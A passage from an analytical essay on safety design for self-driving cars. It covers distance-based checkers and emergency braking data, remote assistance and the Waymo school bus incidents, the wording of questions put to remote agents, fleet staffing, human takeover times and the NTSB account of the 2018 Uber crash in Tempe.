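| Original values | 25.7 m | 1.7 s |
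| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 15.0 m | 1.0 s |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 38.1 m | 2.5 s |
| Front car stops instantly | 39.8 m | 2.7 s |

If the assumed braking value is too high, the checker can apply its rule perfectly and still allow a serious crash. Suppose the designer assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the checker allows a gap of 15 metres, but the car manages only 4 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn. In the worst case, it hits the car in front at about 9 m/s, or 21 mph.

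RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes unsafe. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate beyond the limit. It must then brake at the agreed rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the car ahead. When each dangerous period begins, the gap is just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision, and the next period also starts from a safe gap. The car can apply the calculation to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation manageable.

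The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{front}}$ and does not reverse. A designer can make this assumption safer by choosing a very high value, but the car then leaves such large gaps that it disrupts traffic. At the extreme, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. This seems right to me in principle, but it doesn't help a designer who needs a number before the regulator has chosen one.

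Even with agreed values, the formula needs correct measurements. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on flat, dry pavement, so a car that always kept the worst-case distance would attract few passengers. It proposes dividing the operating domain into small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The hard part is then recognising which region the car is in. If the checker mistakes ice for wet asphalt, it will rely on a proof that does not hold on ice.

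### What emergency braking has achieved

The best field evidence for machine vetoes comes from automatic emergency braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million American vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The study is by PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US government. It uses data from nine manufacturers, covers model years 2015 to 2023, and includes 2.1 million vehicles in relevant types of crash.

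The researchers used crashes in which another car hit the vehicle from behind as a stand-in for its exposure to traffic, rather than measuring how far each vehicle had driven. As a simplified example, suppose cars without emergency braking run into the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times another car hits them from behind. If equipped cars do so only 51 times for every 100, the system has cut these crashes by 49%. PARTS then adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

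Vehicles with automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49.1% less often. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for fatal or serious ones, though the last figure is less certain (95% confidence interval 36.2% to 46.9%). Newer systems did better. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* gives almost the same trend from an earlier PARTS study, but both studies use the same vehicle data, so it is not independent confirmation.

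The results for people outside cars are much weaker. Pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 8.5%. This figure may be more relevant to a robotaxi in a city centre, and it suggests that a veto that works well at preventing rear-end crashes may do little for someone who steps off the kerb.

These percentages include the effect of forward collision warnings, which every vehicle with emergency braking in the study also had, so some of the benefit comes from drivers who heard the alarm and braked. PARTS knew only whether the factory had fitted the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash, which probably makes the system look less effective than it is when switched on. The system was also correcting human drivers, and an automated planner makes different mistakes, so a designer cannot assume that a checker would halve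 the planner's crashes.

The study provides little information about false activations, in which a car brakes for something that is not a danger. These events enter a crash database only if another vehicle hits the braking car. They can then distort the results, because the car is counted as struck from behind. More of these crashes would make equipped cars seem to have had more exposure to traffic, which would make emergency braking look more effective than it is. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage in support of its method, so the distortion is probably small. But a designer needs the rate of false activations per mile as well as the 49.1%, and that rate does not seem to be public.

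### Putting a checker around a learned planner

Checkers have become more important as developers replace hand-written planning software with neural networks. An "end-to-end" planner uses machine learning to convert sensor data into a path or even steering commands. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, find that recent planners of this kind still fail catastrophically in many safety-critical situations, often because they violate physical constraints. Checkers are well suited to catching such violations, since physical constraints are among the easiest things to test. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that most public research offers better test results rather than formal guarantees, and that practical systems will probably need something to monitor or constrain the planner while it drives.

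Developers have chosen different designs. Einride (2026), a Swedish company whose driverless trucks have no cab, combines machine-learned driving with an independent, deterministic checker, which always gives the same output for the same input. This is close to the doer/checker pattern. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes an emergency braking layer that runs alongside the main driving system and has its own sensors and control hardware. The separate hardware makes it less likely that one fault will disable both, but the layer only protects against collisions at the front, so it would not stop the car from drifting into a cyclist beside it.

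NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end system with a second, safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an evaluator monitors confidence in real time and switches to the more conventional system if confidence drops. This resembles Simplex, except that a Simplex supervisor checks for an approaching violation of a safety limit rather than for signs of uncertainty. Because a neural network can be confident and wrong, the evaluator would need another test to catch a dangerous path that the planner rates highly.

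Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a broader checker, a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo uses this layer because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". But the layer is itself based on AI, so it lacks some of the simplicity that makes a checker easy to trust.

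It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's main AI model produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features as well as paths. These descriptions help with checking, because a path can't be compared with a pedestrian's position if the system never outputs that position. However, the same model also produces signals for validating the paths, and Waymo does not explain how far the onboard layer relies on them. If it relies on them heavily, a single perception error could both produce a dangerous path and cause the layer to approve it.

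Waymo may have had little choice but to use AI here, because a checker that enforces traffic law must recognise traffic lights, signs and police officers, and no short formula can do that. An AI checker covers more kinds of error than a simple formula but needs much more evidence to show that it works. A designer could combine the two approaches by using a learned checker for legal questions, followed by a simple distance check with its own sensors.

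Researchers are also trying to check a planner's reasoning. Some recent planners generate a written description of the intended manoeuvre along with the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the two agree, so it could flag a planner that describes yielding to a cyclist but whose path does not yield. This may catch planning errors that a distance check would miss. It cannot catch a mistake that the description and the path share.

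### The cost of false vetoes

A checker can prevent every collision by never letting the car move, so its safety record means little without a count of the safe paths it rejected. *SafetyNet* (2021), a useful early example, tested a learned planner in simulation with and without a fallback layer. The layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Most companies would accept that tradeoff, but a car that hesitates more often also blocks traffic more often and sends more requests to remote staff.

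Even a tiny error rate produces many false vetoes across a fleet. Suppose a checker tests ten paths per second, or 36,000 per hour, and wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car then gets a false veto about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this happens 360 times a day. Many of these vetoes would last a fraction of a second and pass unnoticed, but some would stop a car in a junction.

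How the sensors are combined strongly affects the rate of unnecessary braking. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports Mobileye's point that if any one of three sensors can demand braking, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely. BMW's two-out-of-three vote avoids this. If each sensor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, and the errors are independent, letting any one sensor brake gives three false alarms per 1,000 cases, while the vote gives about three per million. But the vote also ignores a real pedestrian whom only one sensor has detected. Werling and colleagues treat needless hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement, so designers must weigh false alarms against missed detections.

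A strict rule can also stop the car for good reason and then leave it stuck. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulations with deliberate faults in the driving software. The RSS checker could not keep the car moving in any test where an object stayed in front of it. Its interventions also required braking at 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road. A three-channel design, which could choose another plan after a rejection, usually braked more gently. This suggests that a good fallback can matter as much as a good checker, because a car with an alternative path is only briefly delayed by a veto.

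Some false vetoes are deliberate. The self-driving racing car in *HALO* (2025) stops if it loses the connection that carries the race flags, even when it is alone on the track and could safely continue. Its developers accept the lost time because the flags are one of the ways to stop the car in an emergency. This is reasonable on a racetrack, but a robotaxi that stopped in traffic whenever it lost one of its connections would endanger the cars behind it.

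If false vetoes are too frequent, developers may be tempted to weaken the checker or turn it off. Uber had disabled emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a learned planner and its rule-based safety net need to agree most of the time, or the net will keep blocking the planner's manoeuvres. It is usually better to train the planner to stay within the checker's limits, because loosening the limits until the disagreements disappear removes the protection.

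### What a distance rule cannot refuse

A machine veto that checks only distances would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction, or from passing a stopped school bus before any child has stepped out. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin after an assistant's mistake, such a veto would not have stopped it unless someone was near the car's path.

The entry "the car" in an authority table is therefore too vague. For each command, the designer should list the errors a person or the planner could make and then find a test that would catch each one.

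| Error in the command | Test that could catch it | What the test relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Path passes too close to a cyclist | Safe distance | Detection of the cyclist; realistic braking values |
| Path crosses a kerb or hits a fence | Drivable surface and fixed obstacles | Accurate map; sensors that detect low or thin objects |
| Turn is too sharp for the speed | Physical limits | Correct estimate of the tyres' grip |
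| Car enters a junction on red | Traffic law | A reading of the light that does not come from the person giving the command |
| Assistant calls a solid object an empty bag | Size and shape of the object | A separate measurement, which may not reveal its weight |

The last two rows are the hardest, because the car has little basis for rejecting an answer it had to ask for. At a traffic light, one option is to let the car proceed only if its own reading, however weak, does not contradict the assistant's. Another is to require a second assistant to answer separately. Both take time, but a delay of a few seconds is usually less of a problem for a car waiting at a light than for one already in the junction.

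## Asking a remote person for help

Waymo's cars contact remote assistants about traffic lights and many other things, such as whether a cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle. Most of these questions carry little risk, but the answers to a few determine whether the car obeys a signal that protects children. Both kinds of question go through much the same procedure.

### One request from start to finish

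Suppose a Waymo taxi's software cannot determine which of two lanes the cones at a construction site are closing. It sends a request for help to a remote agent. While the request is open, the car can stop or keep driving, and the software continues to process sensor data. The software resolves most requests before an agent answers, though Waymo gives no figure in its letter to Senator Markey.

If the doubt remains, Waymo's system assigns the request to an available certified agent in Arizona, Michigan or one of two cities in the Philippines. According to Waymo's account of fleet response, the agent sees live video from the exterior cameras beside a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video, which helps because the last ten seconds may explain why a truck has stopped.

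The average time from request to the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds", including network delay and the agent's thinking time. Senator Markey had also asked for the longest time, which Waymo did not give. The longest time matters more to a designer, because a car that waits five seconds on average may sometimes wait for minutes.

Finally, the software checks the answer against current sensor data, then follows it, waits or rejects it. Once the car proceeds, the agent becomes available to other vehicles and may therefore never see how the manoeuvre turned out. An agent who misread the scene may learn of it only if someone reviews the log.

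The procedure is different after a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car braked but struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

Zoox and Motional follow the same general sequence, with some useful differences. Zoox's assistants can see the car's planned actions as well as what it has detected, so they may notice that an answer would lead to a bad manoeuvre. At Motional, an assistant who approves a plan the car proposes knows what the car will do as a result. Someone who answers a question about cones does not always know this.

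The mix of questions also changes as the software improves. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because its cars can drive around most of them without help. The remaining requests are probably harder on average, so remote assistants' accuracy could fall even as the number of requests drops.

All of these arrangements depend on the software detecting ambiguity. If it misreads a scene and detects none, it does not request help, which limits how far remote staff can make up for a defect. When Waymo recalled its cars for entering freeway construction zones, its remedy included more remote assistance for cars already inside one, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). All the affected cars had the new software by June 29. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were nevertheless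 involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Remote staff may have had no opportunity to prevent them.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car flagged uncertainty and requested remote help about the right issue. The most reliable account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

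At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, hinged signs on the driver's side that signal other traffic to stop, were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

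An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer came, another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

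The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its account does not explain why the agent answered "No", what was on the agent's screen or how strongly the car's software had identified the signals. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic "prompted" the car to ask. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so the passing cars may not have caused the question.

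The agent who made this error worked in Michigan, so moving all of Waymo's remote jobs to the United States, a popular remedy, would not have prevented it. Much of the criticism of Waymo's remote staff concerns the half who work in the Philippines.

### The recall and the incidents that followed it

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, though for a different reason. The problem first became public in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped at a side street next to a bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

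Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car that was correctly waiting for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the road. The report does not mention remote assistance.

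Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January, the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One on January 14 involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added another incident, from March 25, to its investigation. The district had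 asked Waymo to suspend its service while students were going to and from school, and Waymo refused.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. This is stronger evidence than the district's count alone. But wrong answers from agents and software errors require different remedies, and the finding doesn't show how many incidents involved each.

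Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on witnesses.

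Waymo and Koopman also disagree about whether the cars are worse than people around school buses. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made them better than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse. The answer depends on how many stopped buses the cars encounter, which Waymo is best placed to count. Human drivers are also a low standard here, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident.

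### Why a collision check would let the car go

A collision check allows a car to pass a stopped school bus if nobody is near its path, just as it allows a car to run a red light at an empty junction. Waymo said in its recall report that the system for detecting and avoiding people remained "fully functional" while its cars were passing buses. This is reassuring about the risk of hitting someone, but it also confirms that a car can pass a bus illegally while its collision check is working.

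Stop arms protect children whom sensors cannot yet detect. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², reaching about 14 mph after 10 metres. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 6.5 metres to stop. If a child runs out from behind another vehicle 5 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 9 mph, even though the check has worked as designed. On East Oltorf Street, the cars passing between the bus and the Waymo car could have hidden such a child.

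A separate check for compliance with traffic law would not help either if it relied on the agent's "No" as evidence that the signals were off. The designer therefore has to decide how much one answer can change the software's model of the road.

### Designing the question

The Austin question combined two facts. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle is not a school bus, because its signals are off, or because the agent failed to see the signals. The software receives the same word in each case. It would be safer to ask what the lights and stop arms are doing and to offer three answers: "flashing or extended", "off and folded", and "cannot tell". The screen could also show that "off and folded" will allow the car to pass.

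The wording of the question affects what the car does when the remote agent misses something. If the question is whether a signal is present, an agent who overlooks it will answer "No" and release the car. If the agent has to mark the folded stop arm on the image before the car can move, an oversight is more likely to leave the car waiting. The answer should also expire quickly, because a school bus can extend its stop arms a moment after the agent looks.

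A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a single answer should count. Suppose the car's own sensors make it 90% likely that the signals are active. An agent wrongly answers "No" in 2% of cases where they are active, and correctly answers "No" in 95% of cases where they are not. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16$$

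The numerator is the chance that the signals are active and the agent misses them. The denominator adds the chance that they are off and the agent correctly answers "No". Even if the agent catches 98% of active signals, a car that sets off after a "No" has about a one in six chance of passing a bus that is loading children, because the car already had good evidence that the signals were active before it asked.

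The same assumptions can be used to compare other designs.

| Design | Chance that signals are active when the car is released | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, yes or no | 16% | None beyond the request |
| One agent, with "unsure" allowed; half of those who would have missed the signals choose it | 9% | More waiting and more referrals |
| Two agents must both answer "No"; their errors are independent | 0.4% | Twice the staff time |
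| Two agents must both answer "No"; half of all misses come from a poor view they share | 9% | Twice the staff time |
| No remote answer can release the car against a signal it has detected | Depends only on the car's later readings | Needless waits when the detection is wrong |

A second agent helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, but much less if both look at the same obscured image. The second agent should therefore see a different camera angle or an earlier part of the video, and should not see the first agent's answer. Adding a second agent also causes more unnecessary stops, because either agent can hold the car. If each agent wrongly reports an active signal in 2% of cases, two agents will hold the car unnecessarily in about 4%.

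An "unsure" option works only if agents aren't penalized for choosing it. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws their certification when they make a mistake. An agent who sends a difficult image to a colleague takes longer and may look less capable, so the company would need to count a justified "unsure" as a correct answer. The car also needs a safe default when the agent is unsure, such as staying stopped beside a school bus.

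The last row of the table gives the best rule for school buses. If the software has detected flashing lights or a stop arm, an agent could explain the scene or ask for help on the street, but could not authorise the car to pass. The car would wait until its own sensors showed for several seconds that the signals were off, or until the bus drove away. A false detection would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus, but that delay matters much less than the risk to a child, and a senior team would need a slower procedure for releasing the car.

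This rule would be too strict if it applied to every kind of question. If remote assistants could never overrule the car about a detected obstacle, it would stay stopped behind an empty bag that they could have identified. Designers should reserve the rule for signals where a wrong "go" could kill someone and a wrong "stop" usually delays the car by a minute or two. The rule should also cover railway crossings, provided the car has stopped clear of the tracks.

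The rule can't help if the software never detects the signals. Outside data would cover some of these cases. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. The same data could make a car wait whenever a bus is at a scheduled stop, regardless of the agent's answer.

### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Remote assistants are exposed to it because their screen shows video of the street next to the software's 3D picture of it. If the 3D picture leaves out a school bus's stop arm, the assistant may look less carefully for one in the video.

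The effect was strong in an experiment with radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

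Grading a mammogram takes subtler judgment than recognising a flashing red light, so these percentages do not apply to remote assistance. The result matters most when the car proposes a plan for the assistant to approve, because the assistant sees the suggestion from the start. An operator could reduce its influence by showing the video first and the software's interpretation only after the assistant has answered.

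Automation bias does not obviously explain the Austin error. The question mentioned a school bus with active signals, so an agent who followed its wording would have answered "Yes". The 3D picture might have suggested something else, but the NTSB has not described the picture.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search cluttered images for a target object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agent who handles hundreds of routine requests for every bus with its stop arms out is looking for a similarly rare target. A company could counter this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue. Agents would then see dangerous signals more often, and the company would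 learn how often they miss them.

Waymo uses recorded events to train its remote agents. They take classes, observe colleagues, practise in simulations and work under supervision before they pass a test for each type of request. They repeat the certification every six months. Applicants also take tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility turns requests that an assistant handled poorly into new simulations.

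Working hours vary more than the training does. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's shifts typically last nine hours, and Aurora's last twelve, with rest breaks and a scheme for reporting fatigue without penalty. The companies' letters don't show whether these differences affect accuracy, because none of them gives an error rate for remote staff. Waymo and Motional both measure performance, so they could publish their error rates. Without error rates, outsiders can't check whether a company's training works.

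### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of agents who are busy at any moment depends on the size of the fleet, how often each car asks for help and how long an agent spends on each request:

$$N = \frac{V \times r \times t}{3600}$$

Here $N$ is the number of busy agents, $V$ is the number of vehicles, $r$ is the number of requests per vehicle per hour that an agent must handle, and $t$ is the handling time in seconds. For example, 3,000 vehicles that each make one 30-second request an hour would keep 25 agents busy, or 100 at four requests an hour.

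Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, when its fleet numbered just over 3,000. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could handle at most 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. Waymo keeps its actual request rate confidential, so this calculation does not show that it is short of staff. Many requests may take an agent only a few seconds, or no time at all if the software resolves them first.

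Each agent's workload matters as well as the total. At one request per vehicle per hour, the 70 agents are busy only 36% of the time, but each deals with about 43 separate scenes an hour, or one every 84 seconds. If they answered one case in 200 wrongly, the fleet would receive 15 wrong answers an hour. Most would concern something harmless, such as an untidy cabin, but some could concern school buses or red lights, which is another reason to treat those questions differently.

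The request rate matters more as a fleet grows. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, and at that size, 70 agents could handle fewer than 1.9 requests per vehicle per hour. The company plans a fleet of 20,000, according to a report in Claims Journal, which would lower the limit to 0.42, or about one request every two and a half hours. Waymo says that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves and that it will adjust staffing to match. Both could well be true, but a safety reviewer should ask for the request rate and the number of agents at each stage of the expansion.

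Average request rates also understate peak demand, because a storm or a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. If 1,000 cars each send a request that takes 30 seconds to handle at the same moment, 70 free agents need about seven minutes to clear the queue. Having a second agent check every answer would double the time, so a company that relies on double checks should decide in advance which questions will still get them during a surge.

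When there are too many requests for help, the operator can add staff, answer some requests later or run fewer cars. Waymo automatically moves work to another centre if one has an outage, and it can deploy additional agents. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Every operator should run fewer cars when waiting times for answers pass a set threshold, because hurrying the agents would make mistakes more likely just when the streets are hardest to interpret.

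## Having a person take over the driving

A person who has to take over driving a moving car has a few seconds at most to do so, whereas a car waiting for a remote assistant's answer can usually stay where it is. The person taking over may be a safety driver, who sits in the car and watches the driving system, or a remote driver, who steers from a desk over a mobile network.

### How long a takeover takes

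A takeover has four stages. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the scene well enough to choose a response, act on the controls, and then stabilise the car by returning its speed and lane position to normal. Researchers usually measure "takeover time" from an alarm, or from the moment a hazard appears, to the person's first deliberate steering or braking, so it covers only the first three stages.

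Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across test conditions, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. At 45 mph, a car covers 54 metres in that time. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at something unrelated to the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. This practice effect is a reason to treat laboratory times as optimistic, since a driver on the road may not have taken over for months.

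A fast takeover in an urgent situation can still be a poor one. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more.

People take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph and were asked to resume control when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed would travel about 800 metres. The slow end of the range matters more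 to a designer than the median, because a car that allows only the median time gives half of all drivers too little.

A driver can have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still drive unusually badly for the next half minute. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking back control before their steering settled down.

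In most of these experiments, an alarm sounds when the person needs to take over, so they do not have to notice the problem themselves. This matches a Level 3 system, which has to alert its user. The results are much less informative about safety drivers, who must also catch failures that the software does not recognise and so cannot warn them about.

### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

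People watching for rare events miss more of them as time goes on. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) is the classic demonstration. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each half hour after that.

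In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had participants monitor a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and pick out vehicles that posed a hazard. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded to them more slowly. They also reported that the task was demanding and stressful, which contradicts the common idea that supervisors fail because the job is too easy.

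Both experiments presented far more events than a safety driver sees. Mackworth's participants had 24 signals an hour, while a good driving system may go for days without needing intervention. Improving the software therefore makes the supervisor's job harder. A supervisor stays alert if the car makes a dangerous mistake every ten minutes, but after several uneventful weeks comes to expect that nothing will happen, and investigators call the result automation complacency.

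A company that relies on safety drivers has to plan for this decline. It can shorten shifts, put a second person in the car, or use a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and sounds an alarm when the driver looks away from the road. These measures cost more than telling drivers to pay attention, which probably does very little.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

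| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected her | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicyclist | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Returns to "unknown object" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
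| 1.2 s | Returns to "bicyclist" and finds that a collision is imminent | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Holds back its response | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over as the operator steers | Begins to steer left |

The system detected the woman early enough to stop but failed to predict her path, because each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently standing still. Uber's software also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

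Uber deliberately added the one-second pause before the alarm because its system often detected hazards that were not there. During the pause, the system checked the danger and the operator had a chance to take over. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after the pause, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would only sound the alarm and slow down gradually.

By a rough calculation, braking even 1.2 seconds before impact makes a crash much less severe. At 40 mph, a car is then about 21 metres from the point of impact. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up and then slow it at 7 m/s², it hits at about 22 mph instead of 39, with under a third of the energy. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive at that speed. The NTSB concluded that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of the tests.

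The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched them off whenever its driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with this equipment on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but even if the simulations overstated the benefit, the equipment would probably have saved her life.

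The operator had been streaming a television programme on the phone. The operator steered about one second after looking up, much faster than the 2.7-second average in the experiments. The takeover failed because the operator noticed the danger too late. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

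The car had many safeguards on paper, but each relied on another. Uber could tolerate software that misclassified pedestrians, and could hold back the emergency braking, because an operator was watching. Volvo's equipment was switched off, which left its work to Uber's system and the operator. The operator presumably trusted the car because it had driven itself without trouble for most of the trip.

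Uber had also once put two operators in each test car, but it removed the second after installing a tablet that simplified the monitoring task. A second operator might have objected to the television programme. A camera filmed the remaining operator's face, but Uber seldom looked at the recordings. By March 2018, almost every safeguard depended on one person's attention, which nobody checked while the car was moving. These safeguards could fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly understated the risk of them all failing.

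After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time, and kept Volvo's automatic braking available while Uber's own system drove. The NTSB judged that the changes to supervision "begin" to fix the deficiencies. The braking change is the most valuable because it works even when neither operator is watching the road.

### Driving over a network

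A remote driver goes through the same four stages as a safety driver, but sees the street on video as it was a moment ago, and the driver's steering takes another moment to reach the car. The remote driver also cannot feel the car brake, lean or climb a kerb.

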